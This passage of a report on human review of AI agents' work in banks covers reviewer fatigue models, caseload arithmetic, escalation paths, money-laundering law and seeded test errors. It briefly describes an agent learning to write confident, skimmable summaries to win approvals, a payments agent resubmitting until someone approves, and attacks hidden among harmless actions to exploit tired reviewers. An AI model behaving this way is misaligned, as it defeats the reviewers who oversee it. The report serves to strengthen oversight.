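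Reflexive approvals can also make the agent worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes a feedback loop in which a developer treats approvals as evidence of good work and trains the agent on them. The agent may then learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which leads to more careless approvals. A bank should check a sample of approvals before letting its supplier train an agent on them.

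### A model in which more requests make oversight worse

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who tires because of the system's own requests. A program gives a risk score to each of 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting files. Actions above a chosen score go to a person, and the rest run automatically. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of *C* reviews and then gets steadily worse. At review number *k*, beyond that capacity, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

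1 − 0.02 × (*k* − *C*), but never less than 0.2.

With a capacity of 25, the chance is 50% at the 50th review and 20% from the 65th onwards.

If the program sends the reviewer too few actions, dangerous ones run unreviewed, but if it sends too many, the reviewer is worn out by the time some of the dangerous ones arrive. Turan tried different thresholds and found that the safest one never sent every action to the reviewer.

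| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No people took part in this study. Turan assumed how quickly the reviewer tires and says that the result follows from that assumption. The percentages also depend on the 125 actions, about two-thirds of which Turan had labelled as needing approval or blocking. The study therefore doesn't show that a bank whose agent is wrong on 2% of alerts should send 64% of them to people.

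The order of reviews also matters. In the model, a review affects only the reviews that come after it. If the reviewer handled the most dangerous actions first, routine requests at the end of the day couldn't make those reviews worse, and sending everything for review would be at least as safe as sending less. A bank can sort many of its alerts each morning and put the riskiest first, but a coding agent's user can't sort its requests because the agent often needs an answer before it can continue. Sorting would help less if reviewers who saw a long queue hurried from the start. The random sample should still be spread across the day, or it will mostly measure how well tired reviewers work.

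Turan excludes bank fraud from the argument because a bank usually finds out whether fraud occurred, so it can measure whether the person or the program is more accurate. Money-laundering alerts fit the model better, since a bank may never learn that it wrongly closed one.

In the model, an attacker could also exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the program sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, an attack hidden among 50 harmless actions had a 40% chance of success. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until the number of harmless actions reached about 100. A money launderer who knew how a bank's monitoring worked could try something similar by setting off many alerts with harmless transactions.

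### Finding the best caseload

A simpler invented model shows how a bank might choose the number of reviews a day. Suppose that a reviewer who handles *n* outputs a day, for any *n* from 30 to 90, catches this share of the errors in them:

0.9 − 0.01 × (*n* − 30).

The share applies to the whole day, because someone with 60 files to finish has only six minutes for each and will probably rush all of them. At a 2% error rate, *n* outputs contain 0.02 × *n* errors, so the number of errors caught is

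0.02 × *n* × [0.9 − 0.01 × (*n* − 30)].

That comes to 0.54 errors caught a day at 30 outputs, 0.72 at 60 and 0.54 at 90, so a reviewer with 90 outputs catches no more errors than one with 30, despite reading three times as many outputs.

The best number depends on how quickly detection declines, as the next table shows.

| Fall in detection for each extra output | Errors caught at 30 outputs | At 60 | At 90 | Best number from 30 to 90 |
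|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | 0.54 | 0.90 | 1.08 | 90 |
| 1 percentage point | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 60 |
| 1.5 percentage points | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0 | 45 |

Nobody knows which row best fits a bank's reviewers, so each bank has to measure the decline itself. It could randomly assign reviewers 20, 30 or 40 alerts a day for several weeks and compare how many planted errors each group catches.

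Even in the middle row, 60 reviews a day may be the wrong choice, because the reviewer would catch more errors than at 30 but would also approve 0.48 errors a day instead of 0.06. For large payments, or loan refusals that legally require a real decision, the bank needs each review to be good.

A good risk ranking also makes a smaller caseload more attractive. Under the split suggested earlier, each reviewer reads 20 of the riskiest alerts, which contain 1.6 of the agent's errors on average, plus six random alerts and four tests or second reviews. If the bank doubled the load to 60 by adding 30 lower-risk alerts, of which the agent gets only 0.5% wrong, the formula above predicts that the reviewer would catch about 1.1 errors a day, down from about 1.5. This is because the extra alerts contain very few errors, and reading them would make the reviewer worse at checking the risky ones.

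Thirty a day therefore seems a sensible starting point for the example, until the bank has its own measurements.

### Which remedies are worth their cost

The most promising remedy is to ask reviewers for fewer, more substantial decisions. This saves their time, and the difference in rejection rates, 3% for commands and 39% for plans, gives it some support. Software can settle the factual checks, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews it as a whole. For example, a reviewer could see five alerts about the same customer together, which might also reveal a pattern. The reviewer should still decide each alert separately, so that one careless click can't close all five.

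But reducing the number of requests also lets more errors through. The first stage of Anthropic's automated check wrongly stopped 8.5% of harmless actions. A second, more careful stage reduced this to 0.4%, but the share of real overreaching actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, though the test included only 52 such actions. Anthropic doesn't recommend the check as a replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high.

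**Daily caps** delay no work unless the queue exceeds them. There seem to be no trials of caps on reviews of agents' work, but the arithmetic above is a reasonable argument for them, and they would prevent extreme days like the credit officers' 134 decisions. A cap should allow for difficulty, because one alert about a network of companies may take as long as four simple ones. It must not become a target that everyone has to reach.

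A **minimum viewing time** stops reviewers from approving work within seconds. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, making people wait 30 seconds for the AI's advice worked about as well as making them decide before seeing it. A three-minute minimum would hardly affect reviewers who take 12 minutes, but a careless reviewer can wait three minutes without reading anything. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. It also warns that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of checking well.

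**Breaks** are well supported for long monitoring but less so for reviewing files. Mackworth's half-hour rests worked, while Andersson and colleagues found no sign that breaks changed the nurses' ratings. With three extra ten-minute breaks, each reviewer would complete two and a half fewer reviews a day, or 25 fewer across the team. If errors were evenly spread and reviewers normally caught 75% of them, the breaks would have to raise detection to about 82% to make up for the lost reviews, which is a lot to expect from half an hour's rest. Reviewers need ordinary breaks for their own sake, but a bank shouldn't count on extra ones to make up for an excessive caseload.

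**Rotation** is most useful for people who watch a screen. EU aviation rules say that airport staff who face a steady flow of X-ray images should normally view them for no more than 20 minutes before spending at least ten minutes on something else. People who review alerts would keep having to find their place in half-read files if they switched that often. They could switch at midday instead, perhaps from reviewing closures to investigating doubtful cases. The main expense would be training people for both jobs.

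**Mixing assisted and unassisted work** has some experimental support. In 1996, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people in a flight simulation noticed more of the automation's failures after they had briefly done its job by hand. The weekly investigation without the agent, suggested earlier to preserve skills, would use 5% of capacity and may also improve attention. But once a week may be too seldom to keep people alert, because the manual work in the simulation came shortly before the failures.

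An **appointed sceptic** is a reviewer assigned to argue that the agent is wrong. If one reviewer spent an hour a day doing this for five risky closures, the team would give up less than 2% of its reviews. But Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people assigned to play devil's advocate stimulated less original thinking than people who really disagreed. A bank would probably do better to protect reviewers who have real doubts, and perhaps use a sceptic for a few unusual cases.

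*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* answers the objection that these remedies are unnecessary because users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks a person to authorise actions. The distinction is fair, but the paper reports no trials of its remedies, so a bank should introduce them one at a time, for some reviewers first, and keep the ones that improve detection.

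### When the queue exceeds capacity

When more outputs need approval than reviewers can properly read, the bank should slow the agent rather than lower the standard of review. It could limit how many outputs may wait for approval. In the example, reviewers have time for 200 high-risk alerts a day, so the limit might be 200. Once the queue is full, the agent would stop submitting closures of high-risk alerts until reviewers had caught up.

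When a bank slows the agent, new alerts keep arriving and stay open. Managers can count open alerts, but an alert closed in a hurry drops out of that count even if the closure was wrong. Reviewers should work on the riskiest open alerts first and keep track of how long the others have waited. US banks, for instance, generally have 30 days to file a suspicious activity report after they detect the facts that call for one.

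Suppose a busy day brings 1,300 alerts instead of 1,000, and 260 of them need approval instead of 200. The extra 60 would take 12 hours to review, or two days' work for one person. If the surge lasts a day, the extra reviews can wait, or the senior investigators can help. If it continues, the backlog will grow by 300 in a five-day week, and the bank will need two more reviewers. Overtime might help for a few days, but it would fall to reviewers who were already tired.

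Some payments can't wait, so a bank needs trained staff on call to review them. If nobody is available, the agent should stop taking on payments that need approval, and the bank should tell customers to expect a delay.

A manager under pressure may prefer to raise the risk threshold until the queue disappears, which would repeat US Bank's mistake of capping alerts. Before the agent starts work, a bank should decide how long the queue may get and who will slow the agent down. Reviewers should also be able to ask for a slowdown.

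## What a reviewer does when unsure

Suppose an alert concerns a car dealer who received £30,000 from abroad. The agent proposes closing the alert on the grounds that the money paid for a car. After 12 minutes, the reviewer has found neither an invoice nor anything clearly wrong. If the screen offers only "approve" and "reject", the reviewer will usually approve. The bank's records then won't show that the reviewer was unsure, and nobody with more knowledge will see the case.

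### Why doubt turns into approval

A reviewer can finish a case by approving it, but rejecting it often leads to an argument. BCG, which gives a consultancy's view without measurements, describes organisations that presume the system is right and expect very strong evidence from anyone who disagrees. Reviewers often have to complete tedious administrative steps to justify their doubts, and some organisations have no escalation process. Targets that reward speed add to the pressure to approve, since a reviewer who spends another 12 minutes looking for the dealer's invoice will finish one fewer alert that day.

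Reviewers may also worry about seeming incompetent. Frances Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 employees for a study published in 2003, and most had kept a concern from their supervisor at least once. Their most common reason was fear that others would see them negatively. The study was small and did not involve AI, but it must be awkward for a reviewer to admit being unsure when the agent has written a confident explanation.

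People have little reason to raise a doubt if nobody clearly has to answer it, or if the person who answers can be overruled. The evidence from banks comes mostly from cases that went wrong. ABA Banking Journal (2021), a US trade publication, mentions past cases in which a business line overruled the bank's anti-money-laundering officer about whether to report a customer. Staff warnings about US Bank's cap on alerts are another example. These cases show that escalation can fail even after someone raises a concern, but not how often.

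No published experiment seems to have measured how often bank reviewers approve work they doubt, so the claim that they usually do is an inference from these pressures. An unsure reviewer could also reject the closure, which would send the alert to a full investigation. That is safe, but the investigation could take 90 minutes when one missing invoice would have resolved the alert.

### Building an escalation path

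The screen needs a third button, "I cannot tell", that takes no more effort to use than "approve". The reviewer then picks a reason and adds a sentence, such as "No invoice for the £30,000, and the dealer has never sold abroad before." The reason determines who receives the case, so the reviewer doesn't have to choose. The table lists suggested recipients and time limits for the example bank.

| Reason | Who receives it | Time limit | What that person does |
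|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | Senior investigator | One working day | Finds the record, or decides without it |
| Unclear policy | Owner of the alert policy | Two working days | Explains the rule, and rewrites it if others could misread it |
| Suspected agent fault | Agent's owner, with a copy to the second-line testers | One hour | Looks for the same fault elsewhere, and restricts the agent if necessary |
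| Beyond my authority | Senior investigator | Same day | Makes the decision |

The testers get a copy of each report of a suspected fault because the agent's owner may be tempted to play the fault down. If the policy's owner works in compliance, that person should explain what the policy means and leave the decision on the alert to a senior investigator. Otherwise compliance, which is part of the second line of defence, would start approving the agent's outputs.

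A reviewer who already suspects money laundering should report the suspicion directly to the reporting officer instead of using this button, because the law may already require the bank to act.

Each recipient needs a deputy. If the time limit passes without an answer, software should send the case to the deputy and then to the head of the unit. It should never treat silence as approval.

**The case also needs to stay in a safe state until someone decides it.** An alert stays open, a payment stays unsent and a loan application stays undecided. If a letter has a legal deadline, the bank can send a short holding reply. JPMorgan Chase suggests that an agent that can't safely finish a task should be able to pause, return to a known safe state or hand the work to a person, and should avoid repeated retries. Without a limit on retries, a payments agent that got no answer might keep resubmitting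 the payment until a different reviewer approved it.

An open alert doesn't stop money from leaving the account, so the bank may need to hold some of it. Holding everything could ruin an honest business. UK law allows a compromise, described in the National Crime Agency's *Understanding DAMLs and DATFs* (2025). A bank can set aside the sum it suspects is criminal and let the customer use the rest, as long as the balance never falls below that sum. The bank must still report its suspicion. If the catering company in the earlier example had £70,000 in its account and the bank suspected that £48,000 of it was criminal, the company could still spend £22,000 on wages and food.

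Whoever decides the case should record the decision, their name and the evidence that settled it. The record can be short. Under FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with the US bank regulators, banks need not document a decision not to report a customer, and a short statement is usually enough if they do. A bank that uses an AI agent should document these decisions anyway, because they show where its instructions to the agent and to reviewers are unclear.

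Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose using this record to change the rules. If a senior person consistently approves one type of case, software can suggest a new rule. After that person approves the rule once, similar cases no longer need escalating. Software that learns from past decisions could by itself tighten the agent's limits but never loosen them. This restriction is sensible, but they have not yet tested the design in practice.

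Finally, a reviewer who raises a doubt should get an answer. Without one, reviewers can't learn whether their doubts were justified, and they may stop raising them. The authorities won't tell them, because the UK receives more than 850,000 suspicious activity reports a year and gives no specific feedback on individual ones, according to the National Crime Agency's *Submitting a SAR* (2025). But an organisation can require replies to its own staff. Under Welwyn Hatfield Borough Council's *Anti money laundering policy*, the officer who receives an employee's report must acknowledge it and say when to expect a response. A bank may have to keep confidential whether it reported the customer, but it can still tell the reviewer which evidence mattered.

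### The model banks already have

Banks have escalated suspicions about customers for decades. Typically, an analyst looks at an alert and passes anything unusual to an investigator, who researches it and recommends whether to report the customer. An authorized person then makes the decision.

US examiners check this path using a manual from the FFIEC, a council of federal financial regulators. The FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* says a bank should define how a case moves from first detection to final decision. One person or a committee can decide, but a committee needs a clear way to resolve disagreements. According to ABA Banking Journal, if the business thinks a report is unnecessary because it knows the customer, and the anti-money-laundering officer disagrees, the officer decides.

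The manual describes the decision to report as "inherently subjective" and tells examiners to focus on the bank's decision-making process. If a bank has followed a sound process and decided not to report, examiners should not criticise it unless the failure to report is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. A bank could treat its own reviewers the same way. An honest escalation should not count against a reviewer if it turns out to be unnecessary.

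In the UK, staff report suspicions to a "nominated officer". The officer must consider each report against the other information the business holds, decide whether it amounts to a suspicion and, if so, tell the National Crime Agency. According to *Nominated Officer*, a page of official UK guidance, the officer must also make sure that no transaction continues illegally.

An employee who reports a suspicion to this officer has a defence against the main money-laundering offences, because only the officer then decides whether to go to the authorities. The Gambling Commission explains this in guidance for gambling firms, which are subject to the same Act. The law therefore makes escalation the safe choice for the employee, whereas a reviewer whose screen has only two buttons feels safer approving.

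The officer can face up to five years in prison for failing to report. ICAEW's *The nominated officer*, written for accountants, cites guidance that the officer needs enough seniority to enforce decisions, authority to report without asking anyone else, and enough time and resources. The person who receives the AI cases a bank's reviewers are unsure about needs much the same authority and support. Draft guidance for UK financial firms would encourage larger ones to appoint permanent deputies for the officer, according to TLT's *Joint Money Laundering Steering Group (JMLSG) Consultation*. Under the draft, the officer could delegate tasks but would remain responsible.

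People who are protected when they escalate may escalate everything. English case law sets a modest threshold for suspicion. The possibility must be "more than fanciful", and a vague feeling of unease is not enough. Asking reviewers to state a reason similarly filters out vague unease without requiring proof.

### How the law limits waiting

A US bank usually has 30 days to report suspicious activity, or up to 60 if it has not identified a suspect. Under the FFIEC manual, this period starts when the bank, during its review, knows or has reason to suspect that the activity is suspicious, not when the monitoring system raises an alert. The bank must finish the review within a "reasonable period of time".

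Suppose an alert appears on 1 March and a reviewer escalates it on 3 March because an invoice is missing. On 10 March, an investigator discovers that the invoice is forged. Counted from that day, the bank's deadline is 9 April. But if the reviewer had written on 3 March that the invoice looked forged, an examiner could argue that the bank had reason to suspect then, and the deadline would be 2 April. The bank is safer counting from the earliest note that gives a real ground for suspicion, because leaving a case in a queue may not extend the deadline.

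If a laundering scheme is under way and needs immediate attention, a US bank must telephone law enforcement as well as file its report on time. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Escalation for Expedited Review* (2022) sets out a separate, faster process for urgent cases, in which the report is due within 24 hours of the decision to file. A bank could add an "urgent" box to its escalation form so that reviewers can flag these cases.

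The US deadlines will probably stay the same for now. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed reforms that would let banks concentrate their anti-money-laundering work on higher-risk areas, but the proposal does not cover changes to suspicious activity reports, according to the consultancy K2 Integrity.

The UK requires the report "as soon as practicable" after the suspicion arises but sets no number of days. A bank that moves funds it suspects are criminal may commit an offence, so it can ask the National Crime Agency for a defence covering one specific act, such as paying a closing balance into a named account. It must then hold the money for seven working days, counted from the first working day after the request. If the agency refuses, the bank must hold the money for another 31 calendar days, which a court can extend.

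If the agency doesn't reply within the seven working days, the bank has its defence and can go ahead. Silence is then a kind of permission, which is the opposite of the rule suggested above for escalations inside a bank. The law works this way because the state should not be able to freeze someone's money indefinitely by not replying. A bank doesn't need the same rule for its internal queue, because it can always add a deputy. Each escalation still has a time limit, to protect customers from endless delay.

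The agency also expects banks to make sure nobody can lift a restriction on an account without proper oversight, and to test automated restrictions frequently. An AI agent should therefore not have permission to release money that a person has put on hold. The agency recommends a shared mailbox so that a bank doesn't miss a refusal because one employee is on leave.

### When the doubt is about the agent

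A reviewer may notice that the agent has read only the first page of a three-page bank statement. The reviewer can easily correct this one alert, but the agent may have made the same mistake with every long statement that week. The reviewer now doubts the agent itself, and somebody needs the power to stop it.

In the example, the agent's owner can restrict the agent or switch it off. Any reviewer should have a smaller power, to pause the agent's closures of one type of alert for an hour while the owner investigates. If that type makes up 50 of the day's 1,000 alerts, an unnecessary pause delays only a handful of closures. If reviewers could only stop the whole agent, they would be much more reluctant to act, and the bank could not easily investigate 1,000 alerts a day by hand. For payments, even a short pause can do harm, so the owner or a deputy has to be on call.

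Software can also pause the agent when several people report faults. JPMorgan Chase recommends defining thresholds for this in advance. If reviewers normally report an average of two suspected faults a day, independently of one another, they would report six or more by chance on about one day in 60. A bank that paused the agent at six reports in a day would have a false alarm roughly every three months, which seems tolerable. A single report should be enough if it is serious, for example if the agent has mixed up two customers' files.

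After stopping the agent, the bank still has to correct the work it has already done. If the fault began on Monday and a reviewer noticed it on Wednesday afternoon, the bank has to search up to three days of closed alerts for long statements and reopen the affected ones. Before the agent restarts, the second-line testers, rather than its owner, should rerun it on the cases that revealed the fault, because the owner has an interest in getting it back into use.

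Blycha and colleagues add that when one agent directs others, withdrawing its authority must also cut off the agents below it. Otherwise, in a long chain like the one at DBS, those agents might carry on. They also point out that withdrawing an agent's authority doesn't automatically release the bank from dealings with outsiders who couldn't have known about the withdrawal. If an agent has been agreeing terms with clients, the bank may have to honour what it agrees until they hear that it no longer acts for the bank.

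In this design, a separate checkpoint handles escalation, so the agent can't create, suppress or avoid one. This matters most when the agent is faulty, since its judgement about when to ask for help may be faulty too.

### Two readers and an arbitrator

The path described so far depends on reviewers admitting that they are unsure. In some breast-screening programmes, a case can get a further look even when its reviewers feel certain. Two radiologists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray) independently, and if they disagree about whether to call the woman back for more tests, a third reader or a meeting decides.

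*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports what a second reader added in 99,013 screenings when neither reader knew the other's opinion. The second reader raised the number of cancers found from 616 to 698, but also raised the number of women called back who did not have cancer from 2,312 to 2,842. That is about six and a half more false alarms for each extra cancer. An arbitrator's job is to remove many of those false alarms without missing the cancers.

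Several programmes have published results for the cases on which readers disagreed.

- **England.** Garnett (2011), in *Arbitration cancers*, audited 5,635 disagreements that went to a third reader. The third reader called back 27% of the women, and 128 of them had cancer. These were 3.6% of all the cancers in the audit.
- **Northern Ireland.** Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*, followed 815 disagreements in one unit. Consensus meetings called back 38% of the women, and 40 had cancer.
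- **Norway.** *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* covers 487,118 examinations. Of the 3,024 cancers found at screening, 697 (23%) came from cases on which the two readers had disagreed.

Disputed cases accounted for between 3.6% and 23% of cancers, so a bank can't use any of these figures to predict its own results. But disagreement was a useful warning sign. About 5% of disputed cases in Northern Ireland turned out to be cancer, compared with 0.6% of all examinations in Norway's programme.

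Arbitrators make mistakes too. Of 911 women in Norway who developed cancer between screenings, 117 (13%) had a mammogram that screening staff had considered suspicious enough to discuss and then dismissed. Some of those cancers may not have been visible then. Still, a senior reviewer's decision to close a doubtful alert should be open to later checks, like anyone else's.

A bank could adopt this method on a small scale. Of the 40 reviews a day set aside for tests and second reviews, it might use 20 for blind second reviews, where the second reviewer doesn't know what the first decided. If the two disagree, the case automatically goes to a senior investigator. If they disagreed on one case in ten, senior investigators would get two more cases a day. The comparison with screening is imperfect because doctors, unlike banks, usually learn eventually whether they were right.

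### When escalating is worth the cost

Escalating a case makes sense when the expected loss it avoids is greater than its cost. Let *p* be the chance that the reviewer's best guess is wrong, *q* the chance that the senior's decision is wrong, *L* the loss from a wrong decision and *c* the cost of the senior's time. The reviewer should escalate if

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *c*.

Suppose half an hour of a senior colleague's time costs $60 and a wrong decision would cost $5,000. If escalating cuts the chance of error from 10% to 4%, it avoids an expected loss of $300 (6% × $5,000), five times the $60 it costs. Escalating is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of error by more than 1.2 percentage points ($60 ÷ $5,000).

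If a wrong decision would cost only $500, escalating has to cut the chance of error by 12 points to break even. The reviewer's guess has just a 10% chance of being wrong, so escalating wouldn't be worth the $60 even if the senior never made a mistake. Delay can also make escalating too expensive. If holding a payment overnight costs the client $250, escalating it costs $310 in total, which is more than the $300 it saves.

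Escalation helps only if the senior is better placed than the reviewer to judge the case. A senior with the same file and training may be no more accurate, in which case *p* and *q* are equal. The senior should be able to open more records, or at least phone the customer's relationship manager. Phoning the customer is riskier, since it could reveal that the bank is suspicious.

Some harms don't fit in this formula. A wrongly closed alert could hide human trafficking, and a wrongly closed account could leave a family unable to pay its rent. A bank can put a high value on *L* for such cases or require reviewers to escalate them. A bank also shouldn't use the formula to decide whether to report a suspicion, because it must report any suspicion that meets the legal threshold, even if the expected loss is small.

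Reviewers can't estimate these probabilities for every file, so the bank should turn the rule into a few triggers. A reviewer might escalate when:

- a record that could change the decision is missing or contradicts another
- two reasonable readings of the policy lead to different decisions
- the 12 minutes are over and the reviewer would still be guessing
- the case involves a colleague, or a sum above the reviewer's limit

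### How many escalations to expect

If reviewers escalate 5% of their 300 daily reviews, seniors receive 15 cases a day. At 30 minutes each, these take 7.5 hours, but one senior has only six productive hours in a day. The backlog would grow by three cases a day and exceed a day's work after a week.

One senior investigator can handle 12 cases a day, or 4% of reviews, so the example bank's two can handle 24, or 8%. That leaves room for the two extra cases from blind second reviews and for busy days. Escalations tend to come in clusters, because a new type of fraud or a fault in the agent affects many alerts at once. More than 24 will therefore probably arrive more often than the roughly one day in 100 expected if escalations were independent. When one senior is on holiday, the other can't keep up, so the bank needs a trained deputy.

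Sending policy questions and suspected faults to other people also reduces the seniors' workload. If the queue still grows, the bank should slow the agent down rather than tell reviewers to escalate less, which would bring back the problem the third button was meant to solve.

**Too many escalations** can have several causes, and the reasons reviewers give help to tell them apart. If most concern missing facts, the agent or the software that prepares the file is probably failing to fetch a record. Repeated policy questions suggest that the policy needs rewriting. If one new reviewer accounts for half the cases, that person may need training, or may be noticing things the others miss. Blycha and colleagues suggest that the bank respond to large numbers of escalations by narrowing what the agent may do or requiring a second approver. Narrowing the agent's work seems better, because requiring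 a second approver would add work for people who are already overwhelmed.

A low rate of changed decisions doesn't prove that reviewers escalate too much. Suppose the reviewer's guess would have been wrong in ten of 100 escalated cases. If the senior corrects seven of those errors and introduces one new one, four remain, which is the cut from 10% to 4% used above. The senior has changed only eight of the 100 decisions, yet the escalations were worth five times what they cost.

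**Too few escalations** are harder to notice, because nobody complains about them. The agent may be very good and the files complete, or reviewers may be guessing because they are rushed or because a senior once made somebody feel foolish for asking. JPMorgan Chase recommends looking at patterns of approval, escalation and override together to find rubber-stamping. If a reviewer had a 5% chance of needing help on each file, the chance of needing none in 100 files would be about 0.6%, so a reviewer who escalated none is probably either unusually skilled or not asking. A manager should read some of the files with the reviewer before deciding which.

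The bank shouldn't set a target for the escalation rate. Reviewers who had to escalate 5% of cases would escalate 15 a day whether or not they had doubts about them.

### When the senior is unsure too

A senior who can't decide should first work out whether more evidence could resolve the doubt. If one obtainable document would settle the case, the senior can ask for it and set a date to decide by, even if it hasn't arrived. If no further evidence is likely to arrive, waiting only uses up time before the legal deadline.

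In money-laundering cases, the senior often doesn't have to resolve every doubt, such as whether the car dealer committed a crime. US banks have no duty to confirm the underlying crime, which is a matter for law enforcement, and UK law requires a report on suspicion alone. A senior who thinks there is a real possibility that the £30,000 is criminal has enough suspicion to meet the legal test and should pass the case to the reporting officer. US law also protects banks from customer lawsuits over such reports.

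A bank shouldn't report everyone it is unsure about. A report may lead the bank to restrict or close an innocent customer's account, and investigators have to find the useful reports among hundreds of thousands of others. If the senior reviewer has looked properly and still has only a vague unease, the bank can close the alert, record what would change its decision and check the account again in, say, three months.

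The bank can't pass the decision to the authorities either. The National Crime Agency closes requests from firms that have not decided what to do and want its opinion. It also won't consider a request to do either of two things, so the firm has to choose one act and describe it.

For other outputs, the senior should generally choose an option the bank can reverse, such as holding a payment until the next day if the client can bear the delay. A doubtful loan can go to a credit committee, or the bank can offer a smaller sum. When a committee is split, its chair or another named person should make the final decision, and the record should include the dissenting members' views.

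## Testing whether the review catches errors

*Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (2026), a letter to The Business Times, cites McKinsey's finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable cost of running an AI agent for banking customer service. A bank that spends so much on review should know what share of the agent's errors its reviewers catch. It can't work this out from their ordinary decisions, because it doesn't know which of the outputs they approved were wrong.

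### Why the override rate can't tell

The override rate is the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers change or reject. A bank can calculate it from decisions its software already records, but a low rate can mean either that reviewers miss errors or that the agent makes few. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 outputs, 20 of which are wrong. Reviewers who catch every error would override 20, or 2%, and reviewers who catch 40% of errors would override eight, or 0.8%. If the agent were wrong on only eight outputs, reviewers who caught every error would also override 0.8%.

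Reviewers also reject some correct outputs. Let *e* be the agent's error rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly reject. Then

override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

When the agent's error rate, *e*, is 2%, a team that catches 40% of errors and wrongly rejects 1.2% of correct outputs overrides about 2% of all outputs, the same as a perfect team.

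The override rate can still prompt a closer look. In its summary of Singapore's framework for agents, the software vendor LatticeFlow AI treats low override rates as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, and very short reviews as a possible sign of automation bias. The override rate is also more useful once the bank has separately measured what share of errors reviewers catch. If they catch 40% of errors and correctly override 0.8% of outputs, the agent must be wrong about 2% of the time.

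### How to seed errors

A seeded error is a deliberately wrong output that the bank places in the review queue to see whether reviewers catch it, then removes before it can take effect. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends that EU institutions run a similar test by regularly injecting anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly people respond, as long as this doesn't harm people's work or affect individuals. The ICO's *Human review*, an audit guide from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information. Neither text requires banks to do this.

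Test cases are most realistic when they are based on mistakes the agent has really made. For the catering company that received £45,000 through a linked account, testers could copy the whole file, change the names and amounts, and have the agent write a confident argument for closing the alert, since a tester's writing style might give the test away. The linked account must stay in the records so that a reviewer who looks for it can find it. Nobody who worked on the original alert should receive the copy.

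Each seeded output, planted to test reviewers, carries a label that they can't see and that helps keep it from taking effect. When a reviewer decides, software records the answer and removes the output. In case the removal fails, the systems that close alerts, send payments and post letters should separately reject anything with that label. A seeded payment can also name an account that the bank controls, in case it gets through. At the end of each day, testers check that the number of seeded outputs removed from the queue matches the number added.

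Reviewers who spot a seeded error may escalate it, pause the agent or write to the reporting officer. The software should let them finish and then reveal the test before anyone else acts. Otherwise, an invented customer could end up in a report to the authorities. The bank should also exclude seeded outputs from its figures on the agent's accuracy and from any data it uses to train the agent.

**Varying the type of error.** The seeded errors should include wrong facts, omissions, bad reasoning, policy breaches and wrong payment details, some obvious and some subtle. The bank should weight the results by how common each type is in the agent's real work, because the mix affects the detection rate. If reviewers catch 95% of wrong facts and 45% of omissions, a test with equal numbers of each gives a detection rate of 70%. But if three-quarters of the agent's real errors are omissions and the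 rest are wrong facts, reviewers would catch about 58% of them.

Before the first test, the bank should tell reviewers that it will seed errors, roughly how often, and what it will do with the results. Reviewers don't need to know in advance which outputs are tests, but after each one the software should show them what was wrong and where the evidence was. Each output should have the same small chance of being followed by a seeded one, because reviewers who expect exactly one a day may relax once they have found it. The second-line testers should choose the errors, since the agent's owner would benefit from easy ones.

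### What airports have learned

Airports have used this method for about 25 years. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes a new US system that inserted fake images of guns and other threats into X-rays of passengers' bags. Officials hoped it would make screeners more diligent, and it also recorded their responses. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle to a 1964 discussion of radar operators and industrial inspectors.

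Early results suggested that detection scores can be too unreliable for judging individuals. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, studied 333 people who screened cabin bags, about one in 50 of which contained an inserted threat. If the scores reflected skill, a screener's results on odd and even days should have been similar, but the correlation between the two was only 0.33, even with seven months of data. Among 74 people who screened checked luggage with a harder set of images, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six.

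The cabin images were probably too easy. Nearly everyone scored highly, so the small differences between people were mostly luck. The checked-luggage system also used X-rays of whole bags that experts had prepared. The cabin system inserted an image of a threat at a random place in the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, which made the difficulty vary widely. This is a reason for banks to prepare complete test files instead of changing one line in a live alert.

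The largest study, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), covers 1.2 million inserted threats and 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system inserted a threat into 2.9% of bags. The researchers measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. They cite advice that a reliability of 0.7 is enough to compare groups, but that scores with consequences for an individual need at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

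A screener had to see about 100 inserted threats before the scores reached 0.7, provided the images were hard enough. On average, reaching 0.8 took 214 threats and reaching 0.9 took 481. Over the four years, screeners got better at finding the inserted threats until most scores were close to the maximum. By the last half-year, nobody had seen the 728 threats needed for 0.9. The researchers advise replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

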